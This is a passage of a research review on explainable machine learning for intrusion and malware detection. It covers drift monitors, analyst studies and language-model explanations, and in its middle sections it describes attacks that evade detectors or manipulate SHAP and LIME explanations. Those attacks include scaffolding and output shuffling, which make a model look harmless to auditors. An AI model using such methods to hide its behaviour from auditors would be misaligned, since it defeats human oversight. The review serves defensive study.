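Here $\mu_t[j]$ is the window's median attribution, $\mu_0[j]$ is the reference value, and $m_0[j]$ is the feature's normal variation. If a feature's median attribution rises from 0.10 to 0.30 and its normal variation is 0.05, the shift is 4. E2D2 combines the shifts into one drift score, either the average of the five largest or the largest alone. It raises an alarm when that score passes a threshold set from the reference windows. It explains the alarm with the smallest set of features that accounts for at least 80% of the total shift.

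Nugraha and Bauschert tested E2D2 on five datasets of network attacks, to which they added artificial drift. In one scenario, the values of five features gradually doubled. In another, real attacks replaced 30% of the records. A third added random noise to attack records, and a fourth suddenly shifted five features of normal traffic. They compared E2D2 with four other monitors, one of which applies principal component analysis (PCA) directly to the input features, without an explanation method. The table gives averages over all datasets and scenarios.

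| Monitor | F1 | False alarms per 100 non-drift windows | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| E2D2, best version | 0.802 | 45.3 | 0.857 |
| E2D2, best version, alarm filter | 0.848 | 29.6 | 0.857 |
| PCA on the inputs | 0.868 | 25.1 | 0.951 |
| Distance between SHAP values | 0.810 | 29.7 | 0.895 |
| Difference between distributions (KL divergence) | 0.801 | 23.3 | 0.929 |
| ADWIN, a general change detector | 0.706 | 53.7 | 0.869 |

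Even with an alarm filter that waits for three consecutive windows above a raised threshold, E2D2 had a lower F1 and more false alarms than the simpler PCA monitor. It also had the lowest AUC, meaning its score was the worst of all the monitors' at separating drift from normal traffic. The comparison was biased in E2D2's favor, because the researchers chose the best of 48 versions, and then the filter settings, using results on the same tests.

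A false alarm rate of 29.6% would be unworkable for many teams. A network with a million flows a day produces about 4,000 windows, which would mean nearly 1,200 false alarms on a day without drift. One likely cause is the small reference set, which consists of five overlapping windows covering only 1,500 records. The threshold is based on the drift scores of those same five windows, so later normal traffic can easily exceed it.

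In principle, a monitor tied to the detector should ignore input changes that don't affect the detector, which the PCA monitor can't do. The scenarios barely tested this advantage of E2D2, because the researchers kept the 20 most informative features and counted every constructed change as drift. Changing five features without adjusting the others can also create impossible records. Across the 48 versions, the explanation method made little difference to F1, with a gap of 0.020 between the best and worst.

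One or two features accounted for 88% to 93% of the shift E2D2 measured. E2D2 keeps adding features until it reaches 80%, so a high figure is built in and isn't evidence of accuracy. The figure also describes the shift in attributions, not changes in the traffic. A better test is the overlap between the features E2D2 named and those the researchers altered, which they report for three scenarios. They calculate overlap as the number of features in both lists divided by the number in either. E2D2 named far fewer features than the five that were altered, so it would have scored well below 1 even if every feature it named was correct.

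| Constructed drift | Features named | Share of shift covered | Overlap with altered features | Highest possible overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual growth in normal traffic | 1.4 | 93% | 0.240 | 0.28 |
| Noise in attack records | 1.6 | 88% | 0.120 | 0.32 |
| Sudden shift in normal traffic | 2.0 | 91% | 0.220 | 0.40 |

These averages imply that roughly nine in ten of the features E2D2 named had been altered in the first scenario, fewer than half in the second and about six in ten in the third. Random picks would be right a quarter of the time. E2D2 missed most of the altered features. Its explanations were most reliable when normal traffic changed gradually and least reliable when the attackers' behaviour changed.

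### Importance profiles and fewer labels

Drago, Lorusso and colleagues (2026), in *Online Framework for Intrusion Detection Systems with Explainable Concept Drift Detection*, use attributions to decide when an intrusion detector should learn again. Their detector handles flows in batches of 1,000. For each batch, the system averages the SHAP values, or uses a shuffling test, to get the importance $I$ of each feature. It compares this with the importance in a stored reference batch:

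$$\delta=\frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{f\in U}\frac{|I_{\text{new}}(f)-I_{\text{ref}}(f)|}{\max(|I_{\text{new}}(f)|,|I_{\text{ref}}(f)|)+\epsilon}$$

$U$ contains the most important features of either batch, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If a statistical test detects a change in $\delta$, the detector trains on the next few batches, which people must label, and the last of these batches becomes the new reference. Because the formula measures relative change, a fall in importance from 0.8 to 0.4 counts as much as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01, so noise in minor features can raise the score.

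Drago and colleagues interleaved the two parts of NSL-KDD so that the traffic changed abruptly after about 65 batches and changed back about 20 batches later. The system detected both changes with a slight delay and needed labels for 5.4% of the records, about 8,000. Two existing methods that learn from every record needed labels for all of them.

| Detector | Accuracy, all labels | Accuracy, 5.4% of labels |
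|---|---|---|
| Adaptive XGBoost | 0.978 | 0.933 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.989 | 0.966 |

Both detectors made about three times as many errors, though the researchers call the performance comparable. That may be a worthwhile tradeoff where labels are hard to obtain.

The explanations are plots of feature importance before, during and after each change, and the researchers did not score them for faithfulness. After the old traffic returned and the detector adapted again, only six of the ten features in the first plot were also in the last one for adaptive XGBoost, and seven were for the random forest, though the researchers observed that the plots were similar. By then the detector had learned from both traffic patterns, and it did not return to relying on the same set of features.

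### Restoring a correct explanation

The recovery results for these systems are higher F1, better accuracy or fewer false alarms, all of which measure the detector's verdicts rather than its explanations. A retrained detector can regain its accuracy by learning a shortcut, such as the Google address that identified Dnotua apps in Chow and colleagues' study. An explanation that shows the shortcut is faithful to the detector, but an analyst learns almost nothing about the attack from it.

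Retraining also changes what an explanation describes. Before retraining, CADE lists the features that separate a FakeDoc app from GingerMaster. After retraining on FakeDoc, the family has its own centre, and an explanation of the classifier's verdict lists the features that make the app typical of FakeDoc. The two lists could differ completely and both be right, so comparing explanations from before and after an update can't show whether the update repaired them.

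A direct test would need records from before the drift, during it and after the update, together with an independent account of what each one does. Deletion tests on valid records could then show whether the explanations still describe the current model, and the independent account could show whether they describe the attack. Alharbi and Syed plan a version of the second check for Windows malware. They will translate a file's highest-ranked features into ATT&CK techniques, $T_{\text{map}}$, and compare these with the techniques that capa found in the same file, $T_{\text{ref}}$:

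$$C=\frac{2\,|T_{\text{map}}\cap T_{\text{ref}}|}{|T_{\text{map}}|+|T_{\text{ref}}|}$$

If the features point to four techniques and capa lists six, with three in common, the score is 0.6. The researchers will also measure whether the score is higher for correct verdicts than for wrong ones, and how much agreement a random translation of features into techniques would produce. Many features, such as hashed library names, have no translation, and a file gets no score if none of its top features has one. A low score can also come from a translation error or a technique that capa missed, so it would be a reason to inspect the file, not proof of a bad explanation.

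## Experiments with attackers who alter their inputs

Ordinary drift, such as a switch to a new compiler or backup service, can shift attributions by accident, whereas an attacker can try many versions of a file or connection and keep the one that misleads the detector, the analyst or both.

| Verdict | Explanation | What the analyst gets |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Changed | A correct alert with misleading reasons |
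| Changed | Unchanged | A wrong verdict with the usual reasons |
| Changed | Changed | A wrong verdict with reasons that may support it |

The first case is harmful even though the detector works, because an analyst who finds the explanation unconvincing may dismiss a genuine alert. *Do Gradient-based Explanations Tell Anything About Adversarial Robustness to Android Malware?* (2020) describes the third case as the worst. In that case, the malware evades detection and the explanation that might have exposed the weakness is no longer reliable.

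*SoK: Explainable Machine Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Noppel and Wressnegger, 2024) divides attacks on explanation methods by what the attacker can alter: the input, the model, or the whole system that produces the explanations. An intruder usually controls only the input. Altering the model takes an insider, such as a vendor who wants to hide a flaw from a customer.

### Why a small change can replace an explanation

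Sarpong and Commey explain the weakness for a common type of neural network whose output is made of straight-line pieces. The gradient jumps where two pieces meet, even though the output barely changes. For example, suppose a detector's score is the larger of two scaled features, and any score above 0.3 raises an alert. Both methods below use a baseline of zero.

| Packets | Duration | Score | Integrated Gradients (packets, duration) | SHAP (packets, duration) |
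|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.51, 0 | 0.26, 0.25 |
| 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0, 0.50 | 0.245, 0.255 |

Changing one feature by 0.02 moves all of Integrated Gradients' attribution from packets to duration. SHAP's values hardly change, but a different feature ranks first. Each ranking still describes the detector fairly, because the larger feature does set the score, so a change in the explanation does not prove that it is false.

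Attacks on a model can make explanations of it false. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Slack and colleagues, who trained a model that discriminated on real data but looked harmless under LIME and SHAP. The deception worked because both methods query a model on unrealistic records.

### Five attacks on tree models

Rajhans and Khawarev's *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (July 2026) measures how SHAP values change when an attacker tries to change a classifier's verdict. It extends their attacks on a neural network in *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026) to random forests and XGBoost, a boosted-tree model. The four datasets cover phishing addresses, two sets of network flows (UNSW-NB15 and NF-ToN-IoT) and encrypted traffic (HIKARI-2021).

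Two of the five attacks, FGSM and PGD, need a neural network's gradients, so the researchers ran them only on the neural network. The other three also work on tree models because they need only the model's outputs. ZOO and Square Attack use its scores, and HopSkipJump uses only its predicted labels.

The study's Robustness Index is the model's average accuracy as the permitted change to each feature grows from zero to 0.3 standard deviations. The Explainability Stability Index (ESI) applies the same idea to SHAP values:

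$$\mathrm{ESI}=1-\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\varepsilon_{\max}}\frac{\bar D(\varepsilon)}{\bar D(\varepsilon_{\max})}\,d\varepsilon$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the permitted change and $\bar D(\varepsilon)$ is the average absolute change in the SHAP values. The ESI is 0.5 if the SHAP values change in proportion to $\varepsilon$, and close to 0 if they reach their maximum change at the smallest $\varepsilon$. The ESI scores in the table come from inputs altered by ZOO.

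| Dataset | Model | Accuracy, no attack | Robustness, ZOO | Robustness, Square Attack | Robustness, HopSkipJump | ESI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 | 0.287 |
| Phishing | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 | 0.111 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 | 0.142 |
| UNSW-NB15 | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 | 0.068 |
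| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 | 0.214 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 | 0.159 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 | 0.140 |
| HIKARI-2021 | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 | 0.056 |

A team that tested XGBoost only with ZOO would badly overestimate its security. On the phishing data, XGBoost's robustness was 0.980 under ZOO, nearly the same as its accuracy without an attack, but only 0.362 under Square Attack. ZOO estimates which direction changes the model's score. A tree model's score stays flat until a feature crosses a split, so ZOO usually finds no direction to follow. Giving ZOO ten times as many steps made no difference on the phishing data. Over five runs with different random seeds, the average gap between the ZOO and Square Attack robustness scores was 0.53 to 0.58 on every dataset.

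ZOO still shifted XGBoost's SHAP values. It changed almost no predicted labels on the phishing and HIKARI data, so the low ESI scores there mostly reflect explanations that shifted while the label stayed the same. If the drift never shrinks as $\varepsilon$ grows, HIKARI's 0.056 is the lowest score possible with the study's ten settings of $\varepsilon$. In that case, the SHAP values had already shifted as far at the smallest setting as they did at any larger one.

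But the ESI doesn't measure how far the values moved. A model whose attributions shift by 0.001 at the smallest input change and then stop changing gets the same score as one whose attributions shift by 0.1. A low ESI therefore doesn't mean that an analyst would see a different list of top features.

The normalisation also distorts comparisons between models. When the researchers recalculated the ESI with Square Attack on HIKARI, XGBoost scored better than the random forest (0.176 against 0.093), although its SHAP values had moved about ten times as much. That tenfold difference is itself unreliable, because XGBoost's values are in log-odds and the forest's are in probabilities. Under ZOO, UNSW-NB15 was the only dataset on which the random forest had the higher ESI in all five runs. On NF-ToN-IoT, it did so in three of five. This is too little evidence for choosing a random forest over XGBoost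 to get steadier explanations.

All five attacks were designed to change the verdict, so the SHAP values shifted only as a side effect. An attacker who targeted the explanation could probably shift them further.

### Attacks aimed at the explanation

Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, tested six attacks designed to change an explanation without changing the verdict. They used four datasets covering phishing, malware, network intrusion and fraudulent online shops. For each dataset, they picked one feature, such as whether a website uses HTTPS, and tried to make it look unimportant. The table gives a typical result for each attack.

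| Attack | What it alters | Explanation method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output shuffling | Model's scores | SHAP | HTTPS fell from second place to the bottom of the list |
| Scaffolding | Model | LIME and SHAP | The feature disappeared from LIME's top five for online shops |
| Makrut | Model | LIME | Failed logins fell from first to third for intrusions |
| Biased sampling | Reference data | SHAP | The importance of failed logins changed sign |
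| Data poisoning | One input | SHAP | The ranking barely changed (correlation of at least 0.92) |
| Black-box attack | One input | Integrated Gradients | 8% success on online shops, none on the other datasets |

The four attacks that altered the model, its scores or the reference data worked, but the two that altered only an input mostly failed. Some of the successes were partial. Two variants of output shuffling failed to hide the HTTPS feature, and Makrut cut the intrusion detector's F1 score from 82.13 to 76.89, a drop that a customer might notice.

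The successful attacks would be more useful to a dishonest vendor than to an intruder. In the phishing data, every harmless address used HTTPS and only about half of the malicious ones did, so a detector could do well by treating the lack of HTTPS as a sign of phishing. A vendor could use output shuffling to hide this shortcut from a customer who audits the detector with SHAP.

The failed attacks are weaker evidence that explanations are safe from intruders. Mia and Pritom had to write their own version of the black-box attack because its inventors had published no code. The original paper reported at least 97.5% success on Android malware. Mia and Pritom also removed strongly correlated features from each dataset, which left fewer near-duplicates among which credit could shift. Their results are compatible with Rajhans and Khawarev's, because tiny changes can alter SHAP values without altering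 them enough to reorder the list.

### Changed reasons for the same label

Alharbi and Syed summarise a study by AL-Essa, Atoum and colleagues (2026) that looked for this effect in a neural network on two kinds of security data. CICMalMem22 holds features extracted from computers' memory to detect hidden malware, and the other dataset is a corrected release of the CICIDS2017 network flows. The researchers compared the explanations for each clean input and an altered copy, and found that both SHAP and Integrated Gradients attributions changed even when the predicted label stayed the same.

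AL-Essa and colleagues caution that part of SHAP's instability may come from random sampling in the version they used. Integrated Gradients has no random step, so sampling can't account for the changes in its attributions. The finding is good evidence that, on security data, an explanation can change even when the label doesn't. The new explanations could still be faithful, because the network may have relied on different features for the altered copies.

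### The same reasons for a different label

In *Intrinsic Explanation Stability under Adversarial Perturbations in Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Georgiades, Ioannou and colleagues attacked a detector of malicious firmware (the software built into devices) and found that its accuracy collapsed while its explanations changed little. The detector scores each class by adding up the contributions of eight learned concepts, and those contributions are also its explanation. Changing each byte by at most 4 on a scale of 0 to 255 cut accuracy from 99.4% to about 3%. The explanations before and after the strongest attacks had a cosine similarity of about 0.95, where 1 means the two lists of contributions are proportional.

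Similar lists of contributions can lead to opposite verdicts if large contributions nearly cancel. For example, 5.0, 1.0 and −5.5 add up to 0.5, while 4.8, 0.8 and −5.8 add up to −0.2. The totals have opposite signs, but the cosine similarity between the lists is above 0.99.

*Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (2026) shows that attacks can be designed to force a chosen label while keeping the explanation close to the one for the original label. Several ordinary attacks changed the explanation noticeably, which could have warned an auditor. Time series such as heart readings are smoother than security logs, so the success rates may not apply to those logs. Even so, an analyst shouldn't treat a familiar explanation as confirmation of a verdict.

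### What an attacker can really change

Much of the evidence about manipulated explanations comes from work on images, as do most of the attacks behind Warnecke and colleagues' low robustness ratings. *eXIAA* (2025) presents an attack that disrupts an image's explanation without access to the model's internals and with little change to the prediction. *Evaluating the robustness of explainable AI in medical image recognition* tests ten explanation methods. Many were unstable even when the changes to the image were too small to see, although some resisted deliberate attacks.

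An attacker can change every pixel of an image slightly and still have a valid image, but security data are less flexible. For example, an app either requests a permission or doesn't, so an attacker can't change that feature by 0.01. Mia and Pritom's black-box attack produced domain names with fractional lengths, which are impossible. Noppel and Wressnegger warn that two of their formal results may not hold for categorical or discrete features, because those results rely on the assumption that every point between two valid inputs is also valid.

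Altered malware must also still work. A malware author can usually add unused permissions or harmless data more easily than remove the code that does the damage. Georgiades and colleagues changed the first 1,024 bytes of each firmware file, which include the header a device needs to load it. They acknowledge that their changes test the detector and do not produce runnable firmware.

In network traffic, one change affects several features. A sender who pads packets raises the total bytes, the average packet size and often the maximum packet size, but has little control over the replies. Rajhans and Khawarev changed every feature independently, so some of their altered flows may be impossible. Features are easiest to alter in phishing, because the attacker builds both the page and its address and so controls most of them.

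These limits reduce the threat but don't remove it. El-Mahmoud and colleagues altered flow records to attack a neural network, then repaired the records so that they obeyed the validity rules.

| Attack | Success before repair | Success after repair |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 63.7% | 51.5% |
| PGD | 74.6% | 58.8% |

Repair stopped only about a fifth of the successful attacks. An attacker who searched only among valid records would probably do better, but the researchers did not test this or any attack aimed at the explanation.

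The explanations for the repaired records also differed from those for the original records. The best method, a rule-respecting version of DeepLIFT, had an average cosine similarity of 0.452 between the two sets of explanations across the FGSM settings. Some of this difference may be correct, because many of the verdicts had changed too.

Unlike image attackers, security attackers also don't have to keep their changes small, because nobody looks at a flow record the way people look at a photograph. The changes only have to leave the attack working and avoid drawing attention in some other way.

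### Defences

Adversarial training, which adds altered examples to the training data, is the best-tested defence for a model's verdicts. Rajhans and Khawarev found that it raised XGBoost's robustness to Square Attack on the phishing data from 0.372 to 0.755, with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. The random forest's robustness rose only from 0.184 to 0.340 on UNSW-NB15, and fell from 0.769 to 0.720 on the phishing data. The study did not recalculate the ESI after this training, so it is unknown whether the training made explanations steadier.

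Changes in a model's explanations can also help detect altered inputs. Maseno, Sun and Wang (2026), in *Detecting adversarial evasion in deep learning intrusion detection systems using explainable AI*, used shifts in SHAP explanations to identify altered traffic. The shifts were informative but did not perfectly separate altered from ordinary traffic. An attack that deliberately preserves the explanation would be even harder to detect this way.

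Rules about valid traffic can help an investigator find what the attacker changed. In El-Mahmoud and colleagues' tests, standard LIME ranked an altered feature first in 6.4% of cases, and a version of LIME that respects these rules did so in 15.2%. An altered feature was in the top three in 20.0% of cases with standard LIME and 38.4% with the rule-respecting version. The improvement is large, but the top three features would still mislead an investigator most of the time.

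Mia and Pritom list checking one explanation method against another as a defence against output shuffling, but a second version of SHAP and LIME gave similar results on the manipulated model, so this check is less reliable than it sounds. For biased sampling, they describe a statistical check that compares the model's outputs on the supplied reference data with those on a random sample of the training data. They did not test it, and it works only if the auditor has access to the training data, which a vendor may refuse to share.

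## Studies of analysts and working security teams

Only a study with people can show whether an explanation helps an analyst decide faster or better, and few researchers have run one. A deletion test can show that the explanation identifies the features a detector used, but it doesn't measure the effect on analysts. Nadeem and colleagues classified 75 papers on explainable machine learning in security and found that 58% aimed to help the people who use a model. User studies appeared in only 14% of cases, or about six papers if that share refers to the papers aimed at model users.

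Two newer papers also postpone their user studies. *PROVEX* (2025), whose subtitle mentions enhancing analysts' trust, explains alerts from an intrusion detector but leaves user studies and measurements of stability to future work. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) designs an experiment with 25 participants from a university and 15 practitioners but postpones it because of limited resources and the ethics review.

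### What practitioners say they want

Many of the relevant studies took place in security operations centres (SOCs), where teams monitor an organisation's systems and sort its alerts. *99% False Positives*, by Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, reports practitioners' accounts of having to validate alerts by hand because their tools raise so many false alarms. An explanation is useful to them mainly if it shortens that work.

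For *Everybody's Got ML, Tell Me What Else You Have* (2023), Mink, Benkraouda and colleagues interviewed 18 security practitioners for about an hour each. The researchers described four kinds of explanation, using examples from each participant's own work, and asked whether the explanations would help.

| Explanation | Thought it would help | Had come across it in a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Highlighted features | 15 | 3 |
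| Model's confidence | 14 | 7 |
| Similar past examples | 16 | 3 |
| Highlighted history of the file or address | 16 | 4 |

Most of this enthusiasm was for things the participants had never used. Ten wanted explanations to check whether the model was right, and nine wanted them to understand the security event. Nobody thought a confidence score would help them understand the event. One participant suggested manually investigating anything below 70% certainty. That policy would fail with new-class drift, which can leave a classifier confident and wrong.

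Participants asked for links to earlier events and for the addresses and ports to block. One wanted a way to redact internal details before showing an explanation to a customer. Others worried that a wrong explanation could lead an analyst to dismiss a real attack, or that explanations would give analysts more to read. One said his team already had approved playbooks for what to do next, and a tool's advice might contradict them.

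Rastogi, Pant and colleagues (2025), in *Too Much to Trust?*, surveyed 248 SOC professionals and interviewed 24. The interviewees wanted a short summary, known signs of an attack such as a blacklisted domain, and a next step. They rarely mentioned using feature-contribution graphs while handling live alerts. This seems to contradict Mink and colleagues, but Mink's participants were considering their whole job, including checking models, not only triage (the first quick sorting of alerts).

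Needs also varied by seniority. The nine triage analysts preferred brief summaries, and the 11 incident responders wanted to see how alerts were connected. Only the four senior analysts needed the model's internals, so an ordinary attribution list best suits the smallest group.

Rastogi and colleagues also propose a curve in which trust rises with a moderate amount of explanation and falls when there is too much. They drew it by converting interview statements into trust scores from 1 to 5 and averaging them, so it measures stated trust rather than behavior. Participants were also willing to accept a less accurate model if its explanations seemed relevant and well supported. One reasoned that an explanation that is right 60% of the time would still save time 60% of the time, but this ignores the time wasted when it is wrong. If a right explanation saves one minute and a wrong one wastes two,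 the average alert takes 0.2 minutes longer.

Explanations also take effort to read. The University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, a news item that AI wrote and a staff member edited, reports that a doctoral researcher interviewed 32 professionals and found that AI tools gave them fewer alerts but more supporting evidence to evaluate. The professionals also asked whether they could later defend a decision to an auditor or regulator, which is a reason to keep a detailed explanation on file even if nobody reads it during triage.

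Bhusal and colleagues conclude from their qualitative analysis that existing explanation methods have very poor usability. For system logs, they relied on an interview with one expert, who disagreed with the event that several methods ranked first. If one randomly chosen expert rejects an explanation, the share of all experts who would reject it could be anywhere from 2.5% to 100% (95% confidence interval). The expert was also not given a task, so the interview can't show whether the explanations would have helped or hindered finding the fault. Expert judgement is also limited as a standard because people may not be able to say why they decide as they do. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) study that problem with working operators in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*

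### Needs for logs, flows and malware

Eight of Mink and colleagues' participants did reverse engineering, seven did intrusion detection and three did forensics on individual machines, with some doing several of these. Mink and colleagues did not sort the answers about explanations by data type, and Rastogi and colleagues sorted theirs by seniority. The table is therefore an inference from the participants' examples and from what each kind of attribution can contain.

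| Data | What an attribution highlights | What the analyst still needs |
|---|---|---|
| System log | Words such as "failed password" or "admin" | What happened before and after, and on which other machines |
| Network flow | Statistics such as packet count | The machines involved, what is normal for them, and what to block |
| Malware | Function calls, text strings or hashed columns | What the program can do and how much damage to expect |

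Log explanations are the easiest to read, but they usually cover too little. Rastogi and colleagues give an example in which someone fails twice to log in to a company network from an outside address, then succeeds, and transfers of 10 and 50 megabytes follow, all within three minutes. Each log line means little alone, and analysts said they have to find such connections themselves. They also need local knowledge. For example, a failed login as "admin" is more suspicious if the analyst knows that the machine has no such account.

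Analysts can also read flow statistics, but they can't block a packet count the way they can block an address. If researchers removed addresses from the training data to keep the model from learning shortcuts, a faithful explanation can't include them, and the tool has to display them separately. Mink and colleagues also heard that similar past examples should come from the analyst's own network and from the last 90 to 120 days. Matches from everywhere had confused people. This is much like choosing a local and recent baseline for SHAP, and it has a similar drawback, since a short window would leave out past examples of an old attack that returns.

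*Explaining Intrusion Alert Decisions of Deep Learning-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (Kumar and Thing, 2026) presents a framework that aligns explanations of intrusion alerts with analysts' domain knowledge. This should make the explanations easier to use, but shaping them to fit what analysts expect could hide a detector's reliance on a shortcut.

A reverse engineer can investigate a highlighted malware instruction but has no way to investigate a hashed column. The participants who asked about capabilities, motives and damage wanted a description of behaviour, and DREAM's behaviour concepts come closest to providing one. CADE's test at a company measured how well the system found new malware families, not whether the company's analysts could use its lists of features.

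### Experiments that measured decisions

Researchers recorded how analysts used explanation tools during a pilot in a cybersecurity operation. They found that the analysts used the tools little and that the tools did not make their decisions more accurate. Few other results come from real work, so this one deserves more weight than favourable opinions in interviews.

*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* gave professional fraud analysts payment transactions to review and similarly found no evidence that the explanation methods it tested helped them. Interviews with the analysts were more positive. One said that explanations could point to data worth checking. Another read and double-checked every explanation, and expected to work faster after coming to trust them.

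Rastogi and colleagues report better results from a simulation in which analysts sorted ten alerts with two interfaces, one that gave basic explanations and one that adapted the amount of detail to the analyst's role.

| Measure | Basic | Adapted to role |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per alert | 4.1 minutes | 3.3 minutes |
| Trust matched the model's confidence | 64% of the time | 82% of the time |

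The adapted interface also reduced the analysts' reported workload by 18%. Rastogi and colleagues cite an average of 3,832 alerts per day for a SOC, of which 62% go unread. Saving 0.8 minutes on each alert that analysts do read would free about 19 hours of work a day.

But the researchers don't say how many people took part or whether they judged the alerts correctly. The trust measure is also doubtful because it compares an analyst's trust with the model's confidence, not its accuracy. An analyst who fully trusted a confident but wrong verdict would get a perfect score.

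Context may help more than feature lists. In another study, 13 non-experts sorted alerts with a system that had learned from analysts which context to show. They improved their accuracy by 21.1% and validated alerts 24% faster. The gain may be smaller for professionals, who already know where to look.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (2026) reports a controlled study in which the style of explanation changed security practitioners' accuracy, their workload and how well their trust matched the tool's reliability. The styles were written reasons, confidence displays, counterfactuals (changes to the input that would flip the verdict) and a mixture of these. The paper recommends counterfactuals for experienced analysts, who can explore them. Comparing styles with each other doesn't show whether any of them is better than no explanation. A counterfactual for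 a network flow is also useful only if the altered record could occur in real traffic.

### Reasons written by language models

A language model can write the same kind of explanation for a log line, a network flow or a program's behaviour. It can also look up threat reports published after the detector was trained, which an attribution method can't do. But its explanation may not describe how the detector reached its result.

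What a language model's text explains depends on the model's input. If the model gets the detector's attributions, it can translate them into plain English, and the text is at best as faithful as the attributions. If it gets the alert and investigates for itself, the text explains the model's own conclusion. In the hypothetical flow record with port 4444, for example, the destination address contributed only 0.05 to the detector's score. A language model that investigated the alert might write that the address appears in a new threat report. That would help an investigator but mislead an engineer who wanted to know why the detector raised the alert.

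*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), a survey, describes a system called PAIEL by Kaneko and colleagues, which gives a language model protocol details and other context about a network event. Analysts judged its explanations more accurate and more useful for deciding what to do than those of a baseline model. Their ratings are good evidence that the text made sense to experts, but a reader can't tell from a paragraph what the detector calculated, so the ratings are weak evidence of faithfulness.

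Even experts can overlook errors in a fluent paragraph. Rastogi and colleagues include a model explanation for three log lines: one failed password, a successful switch to the administrator account and an outgoing connection. The explanation labels this a brute-force attack, although the log shows only one failed attempt. It also cites ATT&CK's entry for the Windows command shell, but the log comes from a Unix-like machine. An analyst who followed that reference would look for the wrong commands.

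*Trident* (Saul, Chia and colleagues, 2026) shows how to check such claims, though it tests only detection. The researchers ran Windows programs in a sandbox, an isolated test machine, and gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro reports of what each program did. Across 1,000 programs, Gemini caught 96.2% of the malware but also flagged 8.8% of the harmless programs. Its reasons could be plausible but wrong. It flagged one harmless program partly because the program changed the computer's internet proxy settings. When the researchers turned that reason into a rule, the rule also matched 158 of 7,006 harmless programs.

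They then had Gemini write 13,998 rules from 4,307 malware samples. They kept the 8,648 that ran properly, matched the sample they came from and matched no harmless program from the first month. Checking rules against harmless programs tests the written reasons, because behaviour that harmless programs share is poor evidence of malice. Passing this check on the first month's programs wasn't enough, however, because the surviving rules, used alone, flagged an average of 1.6% of harmless programs across the months of the dataset.

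The full Trident system takes a majority vote among the rules, Gemini and a decision-tree model that reads features of the file. Its F1 score was 0.975 at both the start and the end of the test year, while the decision-tree model's fell from 0.975 to 0.91. A matching rule contributes to Trident's verdict, so it is probably a more faithful explanation than a paragraph written afterwards, but it explains only one of the three votes. Saul and colleagues say that analysts can easily review the rules and Gemini's reasons, but they did not test this with analysts or score the written reasons for accuracy.

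*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) is better designed for testing language models that investigate alerts themselves. It runs five reasoning strategies on the same alerts, for 6,235 investigations in all, and examines how each strategy gathers and uses evidence as well as whether it classifies the alert correctly. This can reveal correct answers that are poorly supported. Each strategy investigated each alert only once, so the study can't show whether a second run would give the same reasons. The main model was GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and newer models may make different mistakes.

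*REFINE* (2026), a paper on alert triage, cites work by Singh and colleagues (2025) in which analysts used language models mainly to understand material and seldom to make the triage decision. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026), which examines practitioners' views, warns that easy access to these models makes it tempting to delegate security questions to them.

That temptation may grow with use. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026) describes a language-model assistant in a working SOC, where analysts said it freed them from routine tasks and left more time for analysis. When it was offline for maintenance, three of them asked when it would be back. One said they would need to see "how the Companion got to the conclusion" to trust it more. Three of the six analysts handled nearly all the recorded tickets, so these comments come mostly from the analysts who used the assistant most.

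No study seems to have tested directly whether a language model's written explanation reflects why the detector raised the alert. One test would be to give the model a false list of attributions for an alert. If the resulting explanation were just as convincing, analysts could not use the model's text to check the detector. Another test would be to keep the alert the same, switch to a detector that relies on different features, and see whether the text changes.

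### Analysts while attacks change

No study seems to have followed the same analysts while attacks changed. *Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defences* (Malamas and Koutras, 2026) comes closest, with a simulated session in which a triage tool's reliability varied. Some participants accepted the tool's advice more and more readily and spent less time on each decision. Others distrusted the tool after an early mistake and kept overriding it even when it was right. Participants were also more likely to accept advice in assertive language, whatever the quality of the alert.

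If this happens in real teams, an explanation that misleads analysts after an attack changes could do more harm than one bad decision, because they might keep ignoring the tool after engineers had fixed it. But the evidence is limited. Malamas and Koutras don't report the number of participants, and not all were professional analysts. They also write that everyone saw the same alerts in the same order, yet they compare people who encountered an early mistake with people who did not. If the order was the same, the two groups may have differed in whether they noticed the mistake, and their distrust may reflect how careful they already were.

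Organisations' criteria for which alerts matter also change, but most triage systems keep a fixed policy, according to *REFINE*. An explanation of why an alert is "important" can therefore become outdated even if the attack, traffic and detector stay the same.

One of Mink's 18 participants wanted to know what had changed in the attacks when drift occurred, and why, instead of just retraining the model on the latest data. Another estimated that hand-written signatures last 30 to 90 days and machine-learning models 90 days to six months, so a useful study would have to run for months. It could give two groups of analysts the same alerts in time order, one with explanations based on an old baseline and the other with explanations based on a current one, and check their decisions against confirmed incidents. A third group with no explanations would show whether either version helped.
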